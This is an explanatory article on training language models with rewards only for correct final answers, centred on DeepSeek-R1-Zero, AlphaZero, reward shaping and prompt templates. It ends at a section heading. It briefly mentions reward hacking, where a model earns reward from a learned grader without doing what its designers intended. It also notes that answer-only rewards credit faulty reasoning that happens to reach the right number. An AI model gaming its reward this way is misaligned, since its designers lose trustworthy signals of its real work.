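# Rewarding only correct final answers: can people state success and leave the method to learning?

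## The idea of stating success and leaving the method open

Since 2024, developers have trained many large language models to reason by having them attempt problems and using a program to check their final answers. The training procedure makes attempts like the successful ones more likely, and nobody grades the reasoning in between. The best-known early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. It learned in this way to write long, self-correcting solutions to mathematics problems. Its success revived an old hope in artificial intelligence, that people need only state what counts as success and a learning system will work out how to achieve it.

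Rewarding only correct final answers may let people state success and leave the method to learning, but whether a training run supports this idea depends on what else people supplied. They chose the problems, wrote the checking program, laid out the prompt and started from a model that had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing. A specification of success, the "what", is everything people supply to define which results count as good. Knowledge of method, the "how", is information about which way of working leads to a good result. The two are hard to separate in practice, and researchers were arguing about where to draw the line before anyone applied this approach to language models.

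### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step the agent is in some state, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect. In supervised learning, people instead provide examples of correct behaviour and the program learns to reproduce them. Rewards have the advantage when such examples are hard or impossible to provide. The chapter *Reinforcement Learning and Its Relationship to Supervised Learning* gives master-level chess and the control of a national power grid as examples of tasks that people cannot perform, or that a few can perform only with great difficulty, but whose results people can still score.

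A language model fits this scheme with little adjustment. Developers first train it on a very large body of text to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and a model that has had only this training is a base model. In the notation of Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, the model gives a text s₁, …, s_k the probability

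p(s) = ∏ p(s_t | s₁, …, s_{t−1}).

For reinforcement learning the prompt x then plays the part of the state and the whole reply y the part of the action, so that the model already is a policy π(y | x). Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward,

max over π of E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from ρ and y from π(· | x),

where ρ is the mix of prompts the trainers use and r(x, y) is the reward for reply y. A base model therefore comes to reinforcement learning with a complete policy in place before the first reward arrives.

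For some years the reward in this formula came mostly from human preferences. Annotators compared pairs of replies, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (which has the same title as the survey) explains that in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a checking function can replace the preference model. If the question asks for the sum of the primes below 20, a reply gets 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. A program that should compute Fibonacci numbers gets 1 if it passes a set of tests. The trainers sample many answers to many questions, adjust the model towards the answers that passed, and repeat this on the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times.

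Lambert was on the team that coined the name in the 2024 paper on the Tülu 3 language models. The team first planned to call them "ground truth" rewards. But "verifiable" also covers tasks where a checker can confirm a result without a single true answer to compare it with, such as programming, where many different programs can pass the same tests.

RLVR normally uses an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result, whereas a process reward scores intermediate steps, such as each line of a calculation. With an outcome reward, r(x, y) depends on the reply only through its final answer, so a reply that lists the primes and adds them up gets the same reward as one that guesses 77. Averaged over many attempts, the reward for a problem is the share of attempts that the checker accepts. Many methods may reach the maximum, so something other than the reward must determine which one the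 model learns.

### The maxim and its defenders

Teachers of reinforcement learning have long taught that a reward should specify what the designers want the agent to achieve, not how to achieve it. Their usual example is chess, in which designers should reward the program only for winning. If they also reward it for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board, it may find a way to collect those rewards and still lose the game.

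The maxim applies only to the reward. Designers who have useful knowledge of method are advised to put it in the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of how good each situation is. A base model is an initial policy learned from human writing, including many worked solutions. A developer who starts from one and rewards only right answers therefore follows the maxim while still supplying a good deal of method.

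In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, draws a broader claim about artificial intelligence from 70 years of research. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Computer Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with self-play (a program learning from games against itself) added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features. Sutton argues that in each field, built-in knowledge helped at first and then held progress back, while general methods that could use ever more computation overtook it. He names search and learning as the two methods that scale this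 way, and concludes that designers should build in these "meta-methods" and leave the contents of the mind to be discovered.

His evidence is four histories that he selected himself, and his claim is about the long run. He grants that building in knowledge "always helps in the short term", so a model that leads its field for a year thanks to human guidance does not contradict him. For the same reason, no single training run can do much to confirm or refute the lesson.

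Sutton later applied the argument to rewards with David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go and chess. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates what the agent proposes before anyone has seen the consequences. An agent that learns from such ratings cannot discover a strategy that the rater underestimates. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure effects in the world, such as exam results for a program that teaches, or resting heart rate and sleep for one that gives health advice. They have the same worry about reasoning. A system that learned to think from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that learned from people 300 years ago might have explained them by Newtonian mechanics. People needed experiments to get past each way of thinking. Silver and Sutton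 see DeepSeek's work as early evidence that the alternative is feasible, and they quote its developers: "we simply provide it with the right incentives".

Their other example from mathematics, AlphaProof, is less pure than that phrase suggests. They credit it as the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking system. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this, and they also expect users' feedback to correct the reward as learning continues. They argue for letting experience dominate, with a small amount of human data to start.

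### AlphaZero, and what its designers built in

The clearest precedent for stating only what counts as success is AlphaZero, a game-playing program (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The designers gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and trained a separate copy for each game. Each copy started from random settings, saw no human games and played only against itself. At the end of each game it received a score of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. It got no reward for taking pieces. In chess it overtook Stockfish, the reigning champion among chess programs, after four hours of training, and it did not lose a game in a 100-game match. In its games against itself, it also played all twelve of the openings that human players use most.

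What the designers did supply shows in the way the program learned. For each position a neural network produces move probabilities **p** and an estimate v of the final result. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then plays out a large number of simulated continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried often. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities **π**, and the program picks its move from these. Training then adjusts the network's settings θ to reduce

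l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the estimate towards the actual result, the middle term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the last only keeps the settings small. So the result of the game affects the choice of moves indirectly, through the value estimate and then the search, which people wrote.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, treats cognition as a function f(a, r, k, e) of innate algorithms, innate forms of representation, innate knowledge and experience. A true blank slate would have a bare minimum of innate algorithms and no innate representations or knowledge. DeepMind had described its programs as starting *tabula rasa*, but its programmers had built in the tree search, the rules and structure of the board, and convolutional layers,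 which apply the same pattern detector all over the board. For Go, AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero also had a sampling procedure that exploited the symmetry of the board. The designers left this out for chess, where it would have hurt performance, and Marcus counts that decision as human knowledge too.

Marcus contrasted AlphaZero with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which received only the pixels, the score and the joystick moves, and had no tree search. If that program could not have mastered Go, then part of AlphaZero's strength came from its additional structure. Marcus had no experiment to show this. He suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go and had not reported that it failed, but he offered no evidence.

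The objection does not depend on that guess. No learner can generalise from experience without some assumptions, and Marcus cites the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no learning algorithm is best for every problem. Choosing an algorithm therefore means assuming something about the problems it will face. Anyone who claims to have specified only success has also made such an assumption, and if the system learns quickly, the assumption was probably a good one. On this view, AlphaZero demonstrates "the power of building in the right stuff".

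The items on Marcus's list are not equally important, though. AlphaZero did not use the symmetry procedure in Go or chess, and it still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40 in Go. That piece of Go knowledge was therefore unnecessary, at least at that level of play (the strongest AlphaGo Zero had trained for far longer and did not take part). Silver and colleagues also kept almost all settings the same across the three games. They did keep the search, which is a method for two-player games with known rules and has nothing specific to chess in it. Even so, the generality is in the training procedure. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero achieved general learning from scratch for three games, but a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well.

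Sutton and Marcus agree almost entirely about what was in the program. Sutton considers search one of the general methods that designers should build in, while Marcus counts it as innate machinery. Under the definition of method given above, Marcus has the stronger case here, because "look ahead before you move" is information about how to work. Sutton's point is that this small amount of information is useful for a very wide range of problems.

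### Three routes by which method can enter

How knowledge of method affects training depends on where it acts. It can change which solution scores best, or change which solution the learner finds first without changing which one scores best. It can also be present in the starting model before any reward arrives.

Rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces changes what scores best, and a process reward can do the same to a language model. Suppose a trainer gives 1 point for a right answer and 0.2 for every step that resembles a human solution. A wrong answer with six such steps earns 1.2, while a right answer with none earns only 1. The trainer meant to help the model reach right answers, but has in effect redefined success as resembling a human solution.

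Some hints in the reward avoid this. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which. Their subject was reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner along the way. Let Φ(s), the potential, be any number the designer likes to attach to each state s, for example a guess at how promising it is. For a move from state s to state s′ the designer adds

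F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward, where γ, the discount rate, is a number up to 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Ng and his co-authors proved that this addition leaves the best policies exactly as they were, however bad the designer's guess. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other form carries a general guarantee: any other addition may lead to worse policies unless one knows more about the task.

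With γ = 1, the reason is simple arithmetic. In a toy game, the learner makes three moves, and the potential is its lead in material, using the usual values (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight, 5 for a rook). The potential is 0 at the start and 0 again once the game is over, whoever wins. Suppose the learner plays two games. In the first, it takes a pawn, then a rook, and loses. In the second, it gives up a knight, then a rook, and wins.

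| | Takes material and loses | Gives up material and wins |
|---|---|---|
| Addition on move 1 | 1 − 0 = +1 | −3 − 0 = −3 |
| Addition on move 2 | 6 − 1 = +5 | −8 − (−3) = −5 |
| Addition on move 3, which ends the game | 0 − 6 = −6 | 0 − (−8) = +8 |
| Sum of the additions | 0 | 0 |
| Result of the game | −1 | +1 |
| Total reward | −1 | +1 |
| Total without the addition on move 3 | +5 | −7 |

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is always Φ(end) − Φ(start), whatever moves were played. The hint adds points early and subtracts them later. In the bottom row, the designer forgets to subtract them, and a lost game scores higher than a won one. For the hints to cancel, every ending must also have the same potential. If a finished game kept its material lead as its potential, the extra points would stay in the total.

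The hint still matters even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that keep a table of Q-values, their running estimates of the future reward for each action in each state. One receives the shaping rewards. The other receives none, but starts with Φ(s) added to its table. Given the same experiences, both make the same updates, and under the usual rules for choosing actions they behave identically. For these learners, the designer can therefore give the same hint through either the rewards or the initial Q-values.

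Wiewiora also recalls earlier findings that an agent's starting values affect how long it takes to reach a goal for the first time. If the values are too low, this time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, whereas with optimistic values in a predictable environment it grows only polynomially. In a training run of limited length, this difference can determine whether the agent learns the task at all.

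His proof covers Q-learning and related methods. It does not carry over directly to the usual training of language models, which keeps no such table. The shaping terms still cancel, however, so when trainers compare whole replies to the same problem by their total reward, shaping adds the same constant to every reply and gives no guidance. People who want to influence what such a model learns first, without changing which answer is best, have to do so outside the reward, through the choice and order of problems or the wording of the prompt.

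The starting model is the last of the three routes and, for language models, the largest. Lambert describes RLVR as taking behaviours that work only now and then in the base model and making them robust. Training can strengthen only what the model already produces at least occasionally, because the checker can't reward an attempt the model never makes.

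## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: what people specified and what the model learned

At the start of its reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero gave the right answer in 15.6% of its attempts at the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students in which every answer is a number. By the end, it did so in 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on this run, attributes the gain to reinforcement learning alone, because nobody showed the model a worked solution during the run. It also describes most of what people did supply.

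### The starting model and the prompt

The base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it to predict text on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to the developers, this text came entirely from ordinary web pages and e-books, and they added no machine-written text on purpose. However, they found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly. The text also included a great deal of mathematics and code, so the developers infer that the base model had seen a large volume of worked reasoning. They credit this exposure with the model's ability to produce plausible solutions, which allowed reinforcement learning to pick out and strengthen the good ones.

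Developers normally put a stage of supervised fine-tuning between these two kinds of training, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research ideas developed, reports that DeepSeek first applied its reinforcement learning algorithm to a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. For R1-Zero the team skipped this stage, which is the most direct way people teach a language model how to work. It hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. Written solutions often leave out the points at which the writer checked a result or reconsidered, and a model that imitates them learns to leave these out as well.

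A base model only continues the text it receives, so the developers put each problem into a template that a solution would naturally follow. The template introduces a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant solves it. It says that the assistant first thinks about the reasoning process and then provides the answer, with the reasoning in one pair of tags and the answer in another. The developers gave no advice on the content of the reasoning because they wanted to see how the model would develop without it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study of the models' reasoning, describes the prompt as still constraining the model to a specific reasoning format. Telling the model to think before it answers also gives it some knowledge of method, though only a small piece that people had already found useful with earlier models.

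### The reward

Each attempt earned the sum of two rewards with equal weight:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward.

Programs computed both the accuracy reward and the format reward. In mathematics, the accuracy reward was 1 if the model's answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The model had to put its answer in a specified place, such as a box, so that the program could find it. It earned the format reward by enclosing its reasoning in the required tags. Neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained.

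For these tasks, DeepSeek's researchers chose not to train a second neural network to grade the attempts or the individual steps of reasoning, partly for practical reasons. They had observed that such graders are open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, meaning that a model can earn the reward without doing what its designers intended. They also wanted to avoid the computation needed to keep retraining the grader.

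### How one training step worked

At each step the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, 512 attempts in all. It drew every token at random according to its own probabilities, so the 16 attempts at a question differed. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compared the attempts at the same question with one another. If attempt i earned the reward rᵢ, its advantage was

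Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the 16 rewards spread around their mean. An attempt that did better than the average for its question has a positive advantage, and an attempt that did worse has a negative one. The size depends on how rare success was. The following values assume that all 16 attempts follow the required format and differ only in whether the answer is right.

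| Right attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

A single success in 16 attempts at a hard question thus counts fifteen times as much as each of fifteen successes on an easy one. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing. For the same reason, the format reward can guide the model only while some attempts at a question break the format. Once all of them use the tags correctly, each earns the same extra amount, which raises the mean by that amount and leaves the advantages unchanged.

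The advantages then enter the quantity that training maximises. Let q be the question, oᵢ the i-th attempt, π_old the version of the model that wrote it and π the version in training. The ratio wᵢ = π(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q) shows how much more likely the new version is to write the same attempt. GRPO maximises the average, over attempts and questions, of

min( wᵢAᵢ , clip(wᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β D.

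Raising wᵢAᵢ makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The clip function keeps wᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so moving wᵢ further in response to one set of attempts does not increase the objective. D measures how far the model is from a reference copy. Its weight β was only 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could move a long way from where it started over the whole run.

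GRPO assigns a single advantage to each whole attempt. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, GRPO makes the mistake more likely along with the correction. If sound reasoning ends in an arithmetic error, GRPO makes all of it less likely. A single attempt therefore gives little evidence about which steps were good, and GRPO can favor useful habits only because they occur more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. The training run provided about 5.3 million attempts for this comparison, with 512 in each of 10,400 steps. It used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, and DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, excluding the base model.

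The choice of GRPO also mattered for the length of replies. The usual alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished reply, which is hard when the model may later contradict what it has written. PPO also penalizes each token's departure from the reference copy. These penalties add up over a long reply, so the developers suspect that PPO discourages length. On a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings, but nearly as well after careful tuning.

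The team had also tried AlphaZero's approach. They prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags and used Monte Carlo tree search to explore different continuations, guided by a network that estimated their value. But a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game can, and the team found it too hard to train a good enough value network. R1-Zero therefore trained without AlphaZero's search, but unlike AlphaZero, it started from human examples.

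### What the model learned

As accuracy rose on AIME, it also rose on similar problems. On the MATH benchmark, which sorts problems into five levels of difficulty, accuracy at the hardest level rose from about 0.55 to 0.90, while the three easiest levels reached 0.90 to 0.95 early in the run and stayed there. A comparison with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek made from the same base model using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, shows the limits of these gains.

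| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, right answers | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad for high schools, 2024, right answers | 43.2% | 88.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions, right answers | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| Codeforces, rating in programming contests | 1134 | 1444 |
| Aider-Polyglot, practical programming tasks | 49.6% | 12.2% |
| IF-Eval, following explicit instructions | 86.1% | 46.6% |
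| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate on general requests | 70.0% | 24.7% |

R1-Zero is ahead on the kinds of task for which it earned rewards and far behind on most of the others. Apart from the fixed format, its reward did not depend on following a user's instructions. It got worse at following them, scoring below its base model's 58.6% on IF-Eval. We cannot tell from this comparison how much of R1-Zero's lead in mathematics comes from leaving out the human examples, because the two models also differ in how much reinforcement learning they had and how long they could reason before answering.

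Other traits of R1-Zero also fit a reward based only on the answer and the tags. The model sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a chain of reasoning, which the reward did not penalize. The developers think the mixing may come from the base model, whose training text was mostly in those two languages. After reasoning, R1-Zero typically gave only the final answer, without explaining to the reader how it got there.

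There are two reasons for some caution about the AIME figure. The team judged its early experiments mainly by their AIME scores, which can favour choices that happen to suit the test. The base model's training text also runs to July 2024, after that year's AIME, so it could include that year's questions. The developers removed texts that shared ten consecutive tokens with the test material, some six million in mathematics alone, but acknowledge that this cannot catch paraphrases. They took the mathematics prompts for reinforcement learning only from competitions held before 2023. The Chinese olympiad is better evidence, because it took place after the base model's training text ends, and R1-Zero's score on it was higher still. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain.

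The replies changed along with the scores. Their average length on the training questions grew steadily, and the researchers describe the model as generating hundreds to thousands of tokens to explore a problem. To measure how often it reconsidered, they counted ten "reflective" words, including "wait", "mistake", "however", "verify" and "check". Three experts had each listed such words and then merged their lists. By the end of training, the count was five to seven times the count at the start. The researchers call the measure both a count and a frequency, so it is unclear whether they adjusted it for the length of the replies. If they did not, some of the rise comes from the replies getting longer. The list also includes "but", which people use for many purposes besides correcting themselves.

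The best-known example of the change is a passage that the developers call an "aha moment", both the model's and their own. An intermediate version of R1-Zero was working on a problem that asks, for a > 1, for the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x.

The model squared both sides, isolated the remaining root, squared again and arrived at x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. A little later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. The fourth-degree equation was correct and factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0. Only one root, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, satisfies the original equation, so it is also the sum. The published extract omits some lines before the interruption and ends just before the second squaring in the new attempt. It shows the model stopping and starting over without being asked to, but not what was wrong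 with the first attempt or whether the second one reached the answer.

### The length limit and the word "wait"

The developers changed one setting during the run, raising the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Both the score and the length of replies jumped at that step, and the developers attribute the jumps to the change.

The higher limit plausibly contributed to the jump, because an attempt that reaches the limit stops before stating an answer and so can't earn the reward. Under the lower limit, GRPO would have made such attempts less likely, even those on their way to the right answer. Doubling the limit could have let some of them finish and earn the reward, and GRPO would then have made long attempts more likely. The team does not report how many attempts reached the lower limit, or a second run that kept it, so it is unclear how much of the jump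 would have happened without the higher limit.

The word "wait" followed a similar timetable. It was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The developers read this as evidence that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. Their description is too coarse to show whether the spikes began shortly before or shortly after the limit changed, so the cause remains open. Something else must have caused the spikes if they began before the change, but if they began after it, the model may have used the extra room to reconsider more, or it may simply have written more of every word, including "wait".

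The developers write that the increase in thinking time was "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". That may be true of the steady growth over the first 8,200 steps. But people raised the limit, which was an external modification, and the developers report that this had a large effect on length.

Some of the growth in reply length could also come from the algorithm. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a bias in GRPO that may make wrong replies longer over training. The widely used form of GRPO divides each reply's contribution by its number of tokens, so a wrong reply of 20,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong reply of 2,000 tokens does. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't include this division, and whether the bias affected R1-Zero is unknown. Either way, longer replies are weaker evidence of better thinking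 than higher scores are.

### The problems

The developers write that they did not explicitly teach the model how to reason. This is true of the reward and of the decision to skip supervised fine-tuning, but people still influenced what the model learned through the problems they gave it. In April 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* described the training data as coming "from unknown sources". The current version of DeepSeek's paper lists four sets of reasoning problems, all in Chinese or English.

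| Subject | Prompts | Kind of problem | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exam and competition problems, from regional contests to international olympiads | Match with a reference number, expression or equation |
| Programming | 17,000 | Contest problems, and bugs from real software projects | Tests of the code |
| Science | 22,000 | Multiple choice, mostly chemistry and biology | Match with the correct option |
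| Logic | 15,000 | Brain teasers from the web and computer-generated puzzles | Match with the correct option or number |

The mathematics set contains no proofs, because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. This is a severe restriction at olympiad level, where many problems require only a proof. In the remaining problems, a solution that relies on a false claim but reaches the right number earns the full accuracy reward, so training favours rigour only where it makes right answers more likely. The science questions have four to eight options, so a pure guess earns the reward between one time in eight and one time in four.

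Some of the generated puzzles target particular skills. The cipher puzzles test whether the model can find and apply a pattern, the deduction puzzles whether it can draw valid conclusions from many constraints at once, and the arithmetic puzzles whether it can handle numbers. Whoever included them had a view about which abilities make up good reasoning. The puzzles give the model many chances to earn reward by using these abilities, without showing it how to solve anything.

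The listed training data are too small to match the reported length of the run. Each step used 32 questions, so 10,400 steps used 332,800, counting repeats. The developers state that this was 1.6 epochs, or passes through the data, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions. The four listed sets total 80,000, or 88,000 if the 8,000 bug-fixing problems that the accompanying text lists beside the 17,000 contest problems are extra. Even with the 66,000 general prompts and 12,000 safety prompts that DeepSeek describes for the later model R1, the total would be 166,000. The supplementary information to the version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), has the same table, and its detailed settings are for a run on a different, 32-billion-parameter model. The gap remains unexplained. R1-Zero may have trained on many questions missing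 from the table, in which case an account of what people supplied through the problems is also incomplete.

People also made decisions that do not appear in any formula. According to the paper's list of contributions, two researchers developed the strategy for selecting the reinforcement learning data, and separate teams handled data, reward design and evaluation for programming, mathematics and other tasks. Three researchers oversaw and monitored the final phase of training. Before the main run, the team tried several base models and gave up on the smallest.

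### Sorting what people supplied

The developers conclude that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. They think unlocking it requires people to supply "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources" rather than large-scale human annotation. Computation alone contains no advice about how to solve a problem. The questions and the verifier mostly specify success, but some of the choices people made in supplying them also carry knowledge of method. The table sorts each item by how it affects learning.

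| What people supplied | Where it acts |
|---|---|
| Reference answers and tests | Define success |
| Format reward | Changes which solution scores best, by adding points for the tags |
| Exclusion of proofs | Changes which solution scores best, since a faulty argument with the right result loses nothing |
| Limit on length | Changes which solution scores best, since a method that needs more tokens earns nothing for accuracy |
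| Choice of problems, including puzzles for particular skills | Defines success, and changes which solution the model finds first |
| Template | Changes which solution the model finds first |
| GRPO, its 16 attempts per question and its other settings | Change which solution the model finds first |
| Monitoring during the run | May change which solution the model finds first, through decisions such as the one at step 8,200 |
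| DeepSeek-V3-Base and its training text | Present in the starting model |
| Decision to skip supervised fine-tuning | Keeps chosen demonstrations out of the starting model |

Several of these placements are open to argument. The length limit looks like a matter of budget, and the team may have intended nothing more. But methods that needed more than 32,768 tokens received no credit, so for most of the run the reward favoured solutions that were both right and short enough. Programming contest tests similarly require code to be fast as well as correct, but they do so deliberately, because speed is plainly part of what people mean by success there.

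The choice of problems is harder to classify. It is part of specifying success, because changing the mix changes what the best policy has to be good at. It also determines which habits are rewarded first, because an easier problem may reward a habit that the model could not yet use successfully on a harder one. People may therefore influence the method a good deal by choosing the problems, even though the right answers don't specify a method.

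The template and the GRPO settings probably contain the least information about how to solve problems. They affect how the model lays out its attempts, how varied those attempts are and how quickly the model changes during training, but they contain nothing about mathematics or programming. The base model, by contrast, had been trained on examples of people setting up equations, testing special cases and correcting themselves. In DeepSeek's early experiments with base models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, which suggests that the quality of the base model can determine whether the method works.

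## Prompt templates and answer formats

R1-Zero's template told the model to reason before answering, which is a small piece of advice about method. The order matters because each token a language model writes depends on the ones before it, so the answer can use the reasoning only if the reasoning comes first. Earlier research that *DeepSeek-R1* cites found that prompts as short as "Let's think step by step" made models substantially better at complex tasks.

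Some templates contain more advice. One for mathematics in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) asks the model to work step by step and then gives two examples "for format reference". In the first, the task is to solve 3x − 5 = 16. The response adds 5 to both sides, divides both sides by 3 and puts the answer on the last line, so the example shows how to solve a linear equation as well as where to put the answer. *PrAg-PO* (2026) trains each model on many templates, 13 for two small models and 35 for a third, collected "to encourage the model to reason differently". For some templates it writes the opening reasoning tag into the reply in advance, and it reports that training then converged faster.

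### Base-model scores under different templates

For a base model, a right answer is only one plausible continuation of a question. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes a base model that continued a question with a wrong answer and then explained why it was wrong, as a teacher might. With a good template, the most likely continuation is a serious attempt at the right answer. The best template depends on the model's pretraining data.

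*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested six base models on 500 questions from the MATH training set. The models received each question with R1-Zero's template, with Alibaba's Qwen template, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, and with no template. A separate language model judged whether each reply tried to answer the question or just continued the text. Llama-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek models tried to answer more often with R1-Zero's template than with no template. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every question without a template.

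The researchers then tested two of the Qwen mathematics models on five benchmarks. The table gives the average share of right answers.

| Text around the question | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Four examples before the question | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen's template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| None | 33.1% | 38.2% |

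On one of these benchmarks, a set of 500 MATH problems, the larger model got 69.0% right with no template and none right with R1-Zero's template. The researchers suspect that Alibaba trained these models on text in which answers directly followed questions, so that a bare question was the prompt most like their training data. If so, the models had already received something close to supervised fine-tuning and were poor substitutes for R1-Zero's base model. The scores don't show how many failures were wrong answers and how many were right answers in a form that the grading program missed.

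These differences affect how much reinforcement learning appears to add. The researchers trained the smaller model with each template on four sets of problems, ranging from 2,000 basic arithmetic exercises to 57,000 mixed competition problems. With a suitable set of problems, the model reached an average of about 40% whichever template they used. Measured from the starting score under the same template, reinforcement learning added about 32 points with R1-Zero's template, 16 with Qwen's and 7 with none. The researchers argue that an unsuitable template destroys ability the model already has, and that reinforcement learning then rebuilds it.

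Their best larger model shows the same effect. Trained with Qwen's template, it reached 51.4%, which is 25 points above its starting score with that template but only 13 points above the base model's best score without one. Attributing the full 25 points to reinforcement learning would therefore count about 12 points that changing the prompt alone would have produced.

The template also affected which problems the smaller model could learn from. With R1-Zero's template, training on narrow sets of problems led to a lower final score. With Qwen's template, the best result came from 8,000 grade-school problems, which were much easier than the test questions. The researchers suggest that when a template suits the model, training only has to reinforce the reasoning it already has, and easy problems can do that. They think a model with an unsuitable template has more to relearn, so it needs practice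 on a wider range of problems.

It is less clear that R1-Zero's own gain was inflated. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered questions less often than any other model in the comparison, and R1-Zero's template helped it. But the researchers did not publish V3-Base's accuracy under different templates, so another prompt might have produced a higher starting score than the 15.6% on AIME that DeepSeek reports.

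A cue of a few characters can bring out careful reasoning in a base model that seems to lack it. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares Olmo-3-7B-Base with a version that, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), was trained with RLVR directly from the base model, with no fine-tuning in between. One of the problems is to evaluate ⌈3.6²⌉ − ⌈3.6⌉², where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so the answer is 13 − 16 = −3. Given the same prompt as the RLVR version, the base model failed in all four attempts. When the researchers began its reply with a short cue ending in "Okay", all four attempts were right, and the first included a check of its own result. The RLVR version, without the cue, was right in 9 of 16 attempts, and 6 of the others reached the length limit. This is a single problem with few attempts, so it cannot show how often a cue would match training.

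Weak baselines may be common in this field. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers claiming that reinforcement learning improved reasoning, and found that the papers had significantly under-reported the models' scores before training. Its suggested causes include prompt wording and mistakes in reading the output.

### The arithmetic of a format reward

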